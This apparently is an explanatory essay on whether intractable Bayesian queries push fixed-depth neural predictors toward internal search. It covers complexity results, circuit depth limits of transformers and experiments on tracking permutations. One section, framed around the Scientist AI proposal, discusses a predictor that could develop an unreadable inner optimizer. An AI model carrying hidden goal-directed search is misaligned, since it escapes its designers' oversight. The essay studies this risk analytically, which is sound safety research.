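# Hard Bayesian queries and whether they push fixed-depth networks toward internal search

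## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. It starts with the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the number of hypotheses can grow so fast that no computer could evaluate them all. Several branches of machine learning nevertheless train a neural network to output posterior probabilities in one quick run. The questions are whether such a network must get the hard cases wrong, and whether training on them rewards repeated computation, tailored to each case, that behaves like search.

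### A diagnosis worked by hand

Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with a cough. One in ten of the clinic's patients has disease A and one in five has disease B, independently of each other. Disease A on its own produces a cough 80% of the time, disease B on its own 50%, and nothing else produces one. A patient with both diseases has no cough only if both fail to produce it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the likelihood of a cough given both diseases is 0.9.

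| Diseases present | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.372 |
| B only | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.523 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.105 |

The products sum to 0.172, and dividing each of them by that sum gives the last column. A query is a request for the probability of y given x under this model. Let y be "the patient has A" and x be "the patient is coughing". In the last column, the two rows that contain A sum to 0.477, so the cough has raised the probability of A from 10% to nearly 48%.

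A blood test then shows that the patient has B. Only the last two rows fit this evidence, so the probability of A given a cough and B is 0.018 / 0.108, or about 17%. The test didn't measure A, but B accounts for the cough well enough by itself that the cough is no longer much evidence of A. Statisticians call this explaining away. It makes the query harder to answer, because the probability of any one disease depends on every other disease that could have produced the same symptoms.

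Each additional disease doubles the number of rows in the table. QMR-DT, a diagnostic network that medical experts built, links 600 diseases to 4,000 findings, according to *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023). Its table would have 2^600 rows, a 181-digit number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a weather example. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and whatever else the question left out.

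### Computing each answer afresh, or training once

The traditional way to answer a query is to run a new computation for it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the best-known method, begins with a guess at the patient's diseases, proposes a change (add B, drop A), accepts or rejects it according to how it changes the prior times the likelihood, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of steps at which the guess includes A estimates A's posterior probability. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and adjust its parameters until the resulting distribution is close to the posterior. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, each new observation requires solving a new optimization problem. Both methods are forms of iterative computation. They repeatedly apply an update to one instance, and the number of updates they need depends on that instance.

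Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless, since answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They doubted that people work this way. In their experiment, 146 people estimated whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what other officers had done. One of the harder queries contained an easier one. When people answered the easier query first, their answers to the harder one correlated weakly (0.28) with what probability theory would derive from their own earlier answers. The correlation disappeared when the easier query came last, which suggests that people were reusing a partial result.

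Amortized inference takes reuse much further by training a network once to map any query directly to an approximate posterior. The heavy computation happens during training and serves all later queries. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) defend one version, the prior-data fitted network, in *Position*. A program draws a hidden cause from the prior, generates an artificial dataset from it, holds back one data point, and trains the network to predict that point from the rest. After many millions of such exercises, the network can make a prediction from a real dataset straight away. Müller and colleagues report that this is more than 200 times faster than earlier methods on small Bayesian prediction tasks, and more than 10,000 times faster on extrapolating learning curves.

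It is harder to say what the network has acquired by then. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, describe MCMC as brute-force search and write that a trained inference machine "can amortize search in a large solution space". This could mean that the search happened during training and the weights hold the results, or that the network runs some shorter search on each query. The network could answer quickly in either case, so we can't tell which from its speed.

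### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through the stack from input to output. Many operations within a layer can run in parallel, so a wide network does a lot of arithmetic in a single pass, but it cannot take more steps in sequence than its layers provide. The network's serial depth is the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. In a fixed-depth network, the number of sequential layers does not grow with the size or difficulty of the input, so the serial depth is the same for an easy query as for a hard one.

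MCMC has no such limit, since it can always run longer. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering also avoids the limit, because it performs a new forward pass for each piece of text, with its earlier output as input. Some networks also send their data through the same layers repeatedly. The puzzle about hard queries applies most strongly to a predictor without any of these devices, which must produce a number in one pass.

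Explaining away shows the difficulty on a small scale. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* describes an earlier method that inferred causes in a single forward pass and picked every cause consistent with the observed effects. At the clinic, it would have continued to attribute the cough to both diseases. That was a defect of one method, and a modest network could easily learn the four-row table above. It is much less clear what one pass can do when 600 diseases are possible explanations for the same findings.

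### What the training signal rewards

A network can learn to output a posterior without anyone computing one. For the clinic, a program would invent patients by drawing their diseases at the prior rates, then drawing a cough or no cough from the likelihoods. It would show the network whether the patient coughs and ask for the probability of A. The program knows whether the patient has A, so it scores the network with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the truth.

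The true probabilities minimize the average log loss. Among coughing patients, 47.7% have A, so a network that outputs 0.477 for them has an average log loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). Ignoring the cough and outputting the prior of 0.1 would raise the loss to 1.15, and an overconfident 0.9 would raise it to 1.26. Müller and colleagues show that the average log loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior prediction and the network's, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two agree. For yes-or-no questions, the right probability also minimizes the average squared error. Where the answer can take many values, a network trained with squared error learns only the posterior mean, as *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, while one trained with log loss learns the whole distribution.

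The result about the minimum holds for a network that could represent any function. A real network has limited size and training, and when it cannot compute the exact answer, the best approximation it can compute gives the lowest loss. That approximation may be a hedged, intermediate probability, even if the evidence settles the question. For example, arithmetic determines whether a given thousand-digit number has an even number of prime factors, but anyone who cannot factor the number does well to say 0.5. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it but more data would not.

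The loss is also an average over the query distribution, so each kind of query counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose one training query in a million is hard, and the network outputs 0.5 on every such query. Compared with exact answers, this raises the loss on each hard query by at most 0.69, and the average loss by less than one millionth. Any pressure to do better on those queries is therefore very weak.

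### Worst case and average case

A problem can be "hard" in two senses. It is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it, even if the difficult instances are rare or contrived. Average-case hardness is relative to a stated distribution and means that no efficient algorithm solves most instances drawn from it. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) recounts that Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s on the observation that problems hard in the worst case might still be easy for most inputs, or for most inputs of practical relevance. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it is still a central open problem whether worst-case hardness can be turned into average-case hardness for NP, the class of problems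 whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The claim that worst-case inference has no efficient algorithm rests on the conjecture that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The conjecture was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). It would be rash to claim further that inference takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a well-known conjecture of that kind about logical satisfiability, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved it. Independent researchers were examining the claim when Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported it.

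Training optimizes a predictor's average performance. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume that their network approaches the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it will receive in use, and they accept that after any finite amount of training it may be overconfident on rare queries. A theorem about worst cases is compatible with both claims.

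### Why hidden search would matter for safety

The same two papers by Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a very capable system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Its central component is a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Given a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the predictor returns a probability. Bengio wrote of such a system in *AI Scientists*, an early sketch of the idea: "It has no goal and it does not plan." People could then consult it about dangerous questions, or use it to veto the actions of less trustworthy AI systems, without worrying about its goals. The case for this would be weaker if good performance on hard queries required the network to search internally, meaning that it generates candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to choose or to generate more. Its weights would then contain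 an optimization process that no designer wrote and that nobody can easily read. The 2026 paper separately answers the objections that an inner optimizer might emerge in training and that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. The worry here is that the intractability could cause an inner optimizer to emerge.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the worry needs all of the following.

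1. Exact posteriors are intractable in the worst case: no efficient algorithm computes them for every model and every query.
2. A single pass of a fixed-depth network cannot compute the hard ones. This adds something to the first premise, which restricts every efficient algorithm however long its chain of steps. The second could also rule out queries that an ordinary program would finish in a second, if the work has to happen in sequence.
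3. Hard queries are common enough, in training or in use, to matter.
4. Stored or hedged answers do not suffice. The network can neither get by on results that training has already put into its weights, nor keep its loss acceptably low with intermediate probabilities.
5. Training then finds iterative computation wherever the architecture allows it.
6. That computation is search, and search of a kind that is relevant to agency.

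The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the first four hold but the fifth fails, the predictor would be wrong or vague on hard queries and contain nothing resembling search. This is an accuracy problem, which wider error margins might contain. If only the sixth fails, the network does refine its answers step by step, but perhaps only as a numerical solver refines its estimate of an equation's root, and few people worry that a solver has goals.

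The second and fifth premises are also in tension. If a query needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the iteration that would answer it does not fit inside the pass either, so training cannot find it there. The fifth premise therefore depends on a middle range of queries that are too varied for stored answers to cover but easy enough that a few dozen rounds of updating, or a loop through repeated passes, would noticeably improve the answer. The argument works only if that range is wide and the training queries often fall in it.

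## Worst-case hardness of exact and approximate inference

The first premise is that no efficient algorithm computes the posterior for every model and every query. The proof converts logic puzzles into diagnosis problems, so any general method for solving the diagnosis problems would also solve the puzzles.

### Bayesian networks, NP and #P

A Bayesian network represents a joint probability distribution compactly, with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The clinic's model has three nodes, with arrows from disease A and disease B to the cough. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of one particular combination of values for all the variables. For a hundred yes-or-no variables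 with at most three parents each, the tables need to store at most 800 probabilities in total (the probability of "no" follows from that of "yes"), whereas the full joint table has 2^100 rows.

The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but there may be no quick way to find one that works. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. #P ("sharp P") consists of the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the assignments that make the formula true. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count above zero shows that a satisfying assignment exists.

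### From a formula to a network

Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), which has two clauses. Its network takes three steps to build.

1. Each variable gets a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause gets a node whose parents are the variables in it. The table reproduces "or": the node is true with probability 1 if at least one parent is true, and with probability 0 otherwise.
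3. A final node S has the clause nodes as parents, and its table reproduces "and", so S is true exactly when all the clauses hold.

A single "and" node with m parents would need a table covering 2^m combinations of their values. For a long formula, the construction in University of Illinois lecture notes replaces this node with a chain of nodes, each of which combines the result so far with one more clause. The resulting network is only a constant factor larger than the formula.

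The coins make all eight assignments equally likely. S is true in the four assignments where x2 is true, and in the one where x2 is false but x1 and x3 are both true, so P(S) = 5/8. In general, P(S) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, a formula given as a hint in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4*. If we learn that S is true, four of the five remaining assignments have x2 true, so P(x2 true given S) = 4/5.

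Posterior queries are enough to recover the number of solutions. Given S, x2 is true with probability 4/5. Given S and x2, x1 is true with probability 1/2, and given S, x2 and x1, x3 is true with probability 1/2. The product is 1/5, the posterior probability of one particular solution. All solutions are equally probable, so there are five. For any satisfiable formula with n variables, the same procedure queries each variable once and fixes it to a value that still has positive probability. A predictor that answered every posterior query exactly could therefore count the solutions in n passes.

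Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is essentially because Bayesian networks can encode satisfiability problems. The counting version of satisfiability gives a stronger result. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proved that counting solutions is intractable even for formulas without negations, with very short clauses and few occurrences of each variable. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, such as the one above. So inference can be hard even when an explanation of the evidence is easy to find, because a posterior depends on the total weight of all the explanations.

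### Approximate answers

A predictor might not need exact posteriors. Huggins distinguishes absolute approximations, which are within a fixed distance of the true probability, from relative ones, which are within a fixed factor of it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that computing either one is NP-hard for conditional probabilities. If an efficient randomized algorithm could produce either with high probability, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized algorithm, which few complexity theorists think possible. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, the result covers any absolute error below 0.5. An error of at most 0.5 requires no inference, since a predictor can achieve it by always answering 0.5.

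Adding a fair coin y and ten spare coins to the network can make the posterior probability that y is true either 0 or close to 1, depending on whether the formula has a solution. The evidence E holds if either y is true and the formula holds, or y is false and all the other coins, both spare and original, are true. If the formula has no solution, E can only occur with y false, so P(y true given E) = 0. If it has at least one, the equally likely outcomes in E include at least 1,024 with y true and only one with y false, so the posterior is at least 1024/1025. An answer within 0.49 of the truth would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

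Sampling can still estimate an unconditioned probability such as P(S) to within a small absolute error. A program flips the coins, checks whether S came out true, and repeats. About 18,500 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence, however many variables the network has. To estimate P(x2 true given S), however, the program has to discard every run in which S came out false. For the small formula, it discards three runs in eight. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, it would keep only about one run in 10^30. MCMC discards fewer runs because it moves between states that fit the evidence, but it first has to find such a state, which for this formula means solving the satisfiability problem.

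Practitioners run into a milder version of this problem. Yu and van Engelen (2012), in *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities*, measured how many samples were impossible, and so useless, on networks built for real applications. The rate was 97% on Munin, a network of 1,041 nodes for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, and 98% on the 109-node Pathfinder, but 27% on Andes and zero on three versions of the medical network CPCS. At a rate of 98%, one draw in fifty is useful, which is far better than one in 10^30. No efficient filter could catch all the impossible samples in advance unless P equals NP, because recognizing them is NP-complete.

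All of these results depend on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, or on a similar one about randomized algorithms. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) also assumes P ≠ NP. A proof that P = NP would mostly undermine the claims about approximation. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a program that can call a solver for NP problems can estimate counts efficiently, so approximate inference would become tractable, while exact counting might remain hard.

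### When the structure of the network helps

Inference is still easy in many large networks. Variable elimination is an exact method that sums out one variable at a time and keeps only a small table of partial results. To count the solutions of (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the method first eliminates x1. Both values of x1 satisfy the first clause if x2 is true, but only one does if x2 is false. The same holds for x3 and the second clause. The total is therefore 2 × 2 for x2 true plus 1 × 1 for x2 false, or five, computed without listing all eight assignments.

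The saving grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of 99 clauses, from (x1 or x2) to (x99 or x100), has 2^100 possible assignments. A program can count the satisfying ones by moving along the chain and storing only the number of partial solutions in which the latest variable is true and the number in which it is false. After 99 updates it has the exact count, about 9.3 × 10^20.

Elimination requires a lot of computation when a variable has many neighbours, because the table of partial results must cover every combination of their values. Treewidth measures this difficulty as the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated, under the best possible order. It is calculated on the network without its arrowheads and with an extra link between any two parents of the same node. The extra link accounts for explaining away, in which observing a shared cough makes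 A and B dependent. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid of g rows and g columns has treewidth g. With yes-or-no variables, elimination takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables times 2^(treewidth + 1). This means about two million table entries per variable at treewidth 20, and more than 10^30 at treewidth 100.

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) examines whether some other structural property could make inference easy when treewidth is high. It considers the easiest possible family of graphs with ever-growing treewidth and proves that even there, no algorithm can handle every choice of numbers in the tables in time polynomial in the treewidth. The proof uses graph minors. A minor is what remains of a graph after deleting nodes or links and merging neighbours, and any inference problem on a minor converts easily into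 one on the original graph. Hard inference problems exist on planar graphs (those that can be drawn flat without crossing links), every planar graph is a minor of some grid, and every graph of large enough treewidth contains a large grid as a minor. Hardness therefore carries over to any family with growing treewidth, provided that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid of a given size isn't too large.

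That proviso, the grid-minor hypothesis, was still a conjecture in 2008. It is the claim that a treewidth polynomial in g guarantees a g × g grid minor, and the best bound known then was exponential in g^5. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved the hypothesis in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, with an exponent of 98. Chuzhoy and Tan (2019) reduced the exponent to 9 in *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem*, and Hajiaghayi (2026) reduced it to 6 in *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*. Only one assumption of the 2008 result remains unproved, a strengthened form of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits.

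*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) also concludes that efficient inference on arbitrary networks requires low treewidth, but its theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If OpenAI's announced disproof of that hypothesis holds up, the theorem no longer supports this conclusion. The main theorem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues doesn't use the hypothesis, although their sharper running-time estimates do.

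### When the numbers help

Both theorems concern algorithms that must work for any numbers in the probability tables. The reduction from satisfiability used zeros and ones, and tables without such extreme values can be much easier. In 1997, Dagum and Luby gave an efficient randomized algorithm for relative approximation. According to Huggins, it requires that changing the values of a node's parents multiply the probability of any of the node's values by at most a factor polynomial in the size of the network. Small probabilities are allowed if they are small for every setting of the parents. Huggins concludes that "determinism" is the source of the difficulty.

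This holds only if the number of observations also stays small, which matters for any system that reasons from a lot of evidence. Suppose that each clause of a 100-variable formula has 100 independent witnesses, each with a 0.9 probability of correctly reporting whether the clause holds, and that all of them report that it does. No single table is extreme, since the ratio is only nine to one. Yet an assignment that violates even one clause is less probable than a solution by a factor of at least 9^100, and there are fewer than 2^100 such assignments. If the formula has any solutions, almost all of the posterior probability therefore falls on them, as it did when the clause nodes were exact. Enough noisy evidence can thus recreate the determinism that the condition was meant to exclude.

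Inference is also easy when there are few hypotheses and the likelihood of each is easy to compute, because a program can score them all. If a patient can have at most two of 600 diseases, there are only 180,301 possibilities to score, compared with 2^600 when any combination can occur.

Liu's results show that both halves of that condition are needed. In Liu's model, the list of possible states of the world is short and fixed. A known program takes the true state and some random bits and produces a signal. A decision-maker who can read the program sees the signal and chooses an action. Unless one action is best in every state, no efficient rule can guarantee, after every signal, a larger share of the best attainable payoff than a rule that ignores signals. This is true even if only two signals are possible. The program can emit a signal only when its random bits, which correspond to the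 unlisted diseases, satisfy a complicated formula, so finding the signal's likelihood amounts to counting the formula's solutions.

Liu also considers a weaker requirement, that choices be good on average rather than after every signal. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, there are still programs for which no efficient rule meets this requirement. But when the number of possible signals is polynomial, simulating the program many times and tallying the results gives nearly optimal average performance.

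### Training for as long as one likes

Amortized inference might seem to escape all this, since perhaps the hard work could all happen in advance, during training.

Complexity theory models this possibility with polynomial-size circuit families. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length, and a family supplies one circuit for each length, with the number of gates growing polynomially. The model does not limit the work needed to find the circuits. The problems these families can solve make up the class P/poly. A network with polynomially many weights of moderate precision amounts to one of these circuits, so a family of ever larger networks fits the model however long training takes.

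Even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability could have small circuits, but Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a strong reason to doubt this in 1980. An NP problem is to decide whether there is an x with some easily checked property. Harder problems alternate "there is" with "for all", such as deciding whether White has a chess move such that, for every reply by Black, some condition holds. The polynomial hierarchy has one level for each number of alternations, and most complexity theorists believe that each level is harder than the one below. Karp and Lipton proved that if polynomial-size circuits could solve satisfiability, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

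Their argument uses the fact that small circuits that decide satisfiability can also produce solutions, by fixing one variable at a time. Given such circuits, a claim of the form "for every x there is a suitable y" is equivalent to "there is a circuit that, for every x, outputs a suitable y". The circuit is small enough to write down, and its outputs are easy to check. The equivalence reverses the order of the quantifiers, and repeating the step shortens any longer alternation to two.

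Since inference encodes satisfiability, a family of polynomial-size networks that came within 0.49 of the correct posterior on every query would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, even unlimited training can't produce such a family. But this result concerns how network size grows with the size of the query, and it applies only when every answer must be accurate. A particular network could still answer all queries about models with thirty variables, and a family of polynomial-size networks could be right on all but a tiny share of queries without collapsing the hierarchy.

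### Why this hardness doesn't favour iteration

NP-hardness does not show that a network needs to iterate to solve the hard cases, because whatever it rules out for a single pass, it also rules out for a polynomial-time loop. Suppose that one pass takes n^2 operations and a loop repeats it n^3 times. The whole computation takes n^5 operations, which is still polynomial, and unrolling the loop gives one long circuit of polynomial size. The same limit applies to MCMC and internal search if they must finish in polynomial time.

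A loop that ran for 2^n steps could solve the problem by brute force, but it would take too long when n is large. With 100 variables, a machine that checked 10^18 assignments a second would need about 40,000 years. A thousand times as much computation lets brute force handle only ten more variables, and a wider network could gain the same improvement by checking assignments in parallel. Iteration would need fewer weights because it can reuse them, but that advantage is unrelated to NP-hardness.

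Any case for iteration has to come from queries that an ordinary program can answer. One example is the chain of 99 clauses, which is far from NP-hard and which the obvious method solves in 99 sequential steps. Whether a network with a few dozen layers can answer it without those steps depends on the network's serial depth.

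## What a single pass of a fixed-depth network can compute

NP-hardness concerns the total number of steps in a computation. A fixed-depth network can also perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, because it works in a fixed number of rounds.

The usual way of solving a problem can take more sequential steps than the problem requires. A program that moves along the chain of 99 clauses makes 99 updates, each of which multiplies a pair of counts by a 2 × 2 table. Because the grouping of these multiplications doesn't affect the result, a parallel machine can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, leaving 50 tables, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. This takes seven rounds instead of 99 steps, and a network with a few dozen layers has enough layers for seven rounds. To find queries that need a long sequence of steps, we need a measure of depth that depends on the problem and not on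 one method of solving it.

### Circuits of constant depth

Circuit complexity classifies problems by the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuits that solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the computation takes if every gate has its own processor. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), both surveys, define the three classes that matter here.

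- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may read any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These make it possible to count in constant depth.
- NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a constant number of levels.

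TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, and NC1 contains TC0. Much of this section depends on whether NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, which is an open question.

Constant depth is enough for some tasks that look sequential. People add long numbers by carrying digits from right to left. But a carry reaches a position exactly when some lower position produces one and every position in between passes it on. This is an OR of ANDs, so a circuit can check all the cases at once. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that TC0 also contains multiplication, division and sorting. The carry circuit shows that fixed depth does not prevent multi-digit addition, although Yuan and colleagues list it among the things that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute. In the experiments they cite, trained networks fail on problems with more steps than their training problems had, which is a failure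 of learning.

### Why a transformer falls in TC0

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a short piece of text) in a sequence. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted average of the numbers for other tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass lies in TC0 if the network has a fixed number of layers and its precision in bits is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, proofs of this kind replace each part of the network with a small circuit and then join the circuits together. Attention is the hard part because it has to average as many numbers as there are tokens. Majority gates can do the counting this requires in constant depth. A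 fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant, so the whole pass still has constant depth.

Attention needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length because it averages over tokens. If one token in a million carries the relevant information, its share of a uniform average is one millionth, which takes about 20 bits to represent. With a constant number of bits, a single token's share of a long average rounds to zero, and the transformer can compute only functions in AC0. The TC0 bound is close to exact, because sufficiently wide transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0. The bound applies whether the predictor outputs a probability or a word, since both come from the same pass.

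### Tracking a shuffled row of cards

Suppose five cards lie face down in the order ABCDE. Someone rearranges them repeatedly, each time using one of 60 permitted moves, and an observer learns each move. The permitted moves are the even permutations of five objects, meaning the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They form a group, called A5, because any two in a row amount to a single permitted move and a permitted move undoes each one. The query is the probability that the cards are now in order y, given the starting order and all the moves.

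This is about as easy as Bayesian inference gets. The posterior puts probability 1 on one of 60 orders, and each observation requires one lookup in a 60-by-60 table. If the reports were sometimes wrong, the posterior would spread over the 60 orders, and each update would take 3,600 multiplications. A laptop could still process thousands of moves in well under a second. The hidden states form a chain, so variable elimination is efficient.

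The order of the moves matters, however. One move might put the third card in first place, shifting the first two to the right, and another might put the fifth card in third place, shifting the third and fourth to the right. Starting from ABCDE, making the first move and then the second gives CAEBD, while the opposite order gives EABCD. Order doesn't matter for a token on a ring of 60 positions, where each move advances the token by a known amount. This hidden state also has 60 values and takes one update per observation, but majority gates can add up all the amounts at once.

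A 1989 result by David Barrington explains why nobody expects a similar shortcut for the cards. A sequence of moves can represent a statement by amounting to some move p if the statement is true and to no change if it is false. A second sequence can represent another statement in the same way, with a move q. To combine them, we perform the first sequence, the second, the reverse of the first, and the reverse of the second. Everything cancels if either statement is false, but if both are true and the order of p and q matters, some rearrangement is left over. The combined sequence therefore computes "and", and nesting this construction reproduces an entire logical formula. In some groups the leftover rearrangements vanish after a few levels of nesting, but in A5 they don't have to, so a constant-depth circuit that could track the cards could solve every problem in NC1.

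This only shows that some sequences of moves are hard. Building on a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, He and colleagues show that random sequences are hard too. On uniformly random moves, any polynomial-size circuit of constant depth beats the 1/60 accuracy of a blind guess by at most a margin that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the sequence length.

Their proof disguises a sequence of moves using random moves h0, h1, h2 and so on. The first real move becomes "undo h0, make the move, do h1", the second becomes "undo h1, make the move, do h2", and so on. Neighbouring "do" and "undo" steps cancel, so the true result is easy to recover from the disguised one. Yet the disguised sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was. A circuit that beat guessing on random sequences would therefore provide a hint about any sequence, and combining the hints from many disguised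 copies, run in parallel, would reveal the answer.

The result assumes a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. A September 2026 paper by He and colleagues lists the conjecture as open. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of all problems with efficient algorithms. If the two were equal, constant depth would be enough for every efficient computation, and the asymptotic argument for the second premise would fail. Complexity theorists generally believe that P is much larger than TC0.

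### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it under its input distribution. Running a fixed transformer a constant number of times amounts to one such circuit, so the ceiling limits every such procedure, however long or cleverly anyone trained the transformer. They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

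- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit answers every input correctly.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed margin as inputs grow, so that every shallow circuit fails on a fixed share of them.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing, up to a negligible amount.

Inherent seriality alone does little to stop a predictor from reaching a low average loss, because the queries it fails on may be a vanishing share of the total. In the card example, suppose that almost every sequence contains at most three real moves, and that all the other entries leave the cards alone. A shallow circuit can find the real moves by counting, then look up their combined effect in a table with 216,000 entries. With this query distribution, the ceiling approaches 1, although the problem is still inherently serial.

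The table compares four groups. Its last column gives the approximate accuracy of small networks that He and colleagues trained to answer in a single pass.

| Hidden state | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Trained network, one pass, 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 (60 elements; order matters, but the group breaks down into parts where it doesn't) | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
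| S5 (all 120 permutations of five cards) | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 (the 60 even permutations) | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

For S5, a circuit can count the odd moves to tell whether the final arrangement is even or odd, which halves the possibilities. For A4 × Z5, a shallow circuit could find the whole answer, but the trained networks computed only the part that doesn't depend on order and guessed the rest. Training may therefore fail to find a computation that the network's depth allows.

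### What small networks learned

The networks had two, four or eight layers and trained on random sequences. Some learned to write the running result after each move before answering. These networks were always right on A5, at every length up to 128. Replacing the written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template lowered accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

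Other networks had to answer in one pass, although during training they received the correct running result as a target at every position. Accuracy on A5 collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, while a network with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64. The networks could track the cards for about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Eight layers handled about fourteen moves per layer, so the network must have been combining moves in parallel rather than making one update in each layer. The number of moves the networks could track also grew faster than the number of layers.

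Some of the failures had nothing to do with depth. Networks trained only on the final answer learned nothing, even on the ring of 60 positions with just eight moves. This matters for predictors because a posterior network trained only on the outcome of each query gets the same weaker signal. Networks that had to write down every second result, and so combine two moves per written step, also did no better than guessing, even though a four-layer network can follow about 30 moves in one pass.

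### Adding depth with written steps and loops

A written chain of thought with a thousand tokens gives a language model a thousand passes in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how a transformer's computing power depends on the length of this chain. If the length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays in TC0. A chain proportional to the input length lets it compute every function that a program can compute in linear time, and with chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The tokens add depth only if they carry intermediate results, since filler tokens just give the network more positions to work with in parallel.

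Looping through the same layers, or feeding a list of internal numbers back to the first layer in place of a token, raises the limit in the same way without producing text. He and colleagues show that the ceiling still applies if the number of rounds is constant. To escape it on long inputs, the number of rounds has to grow with the input. (Whether training makes good use of such loops is a separate question.)

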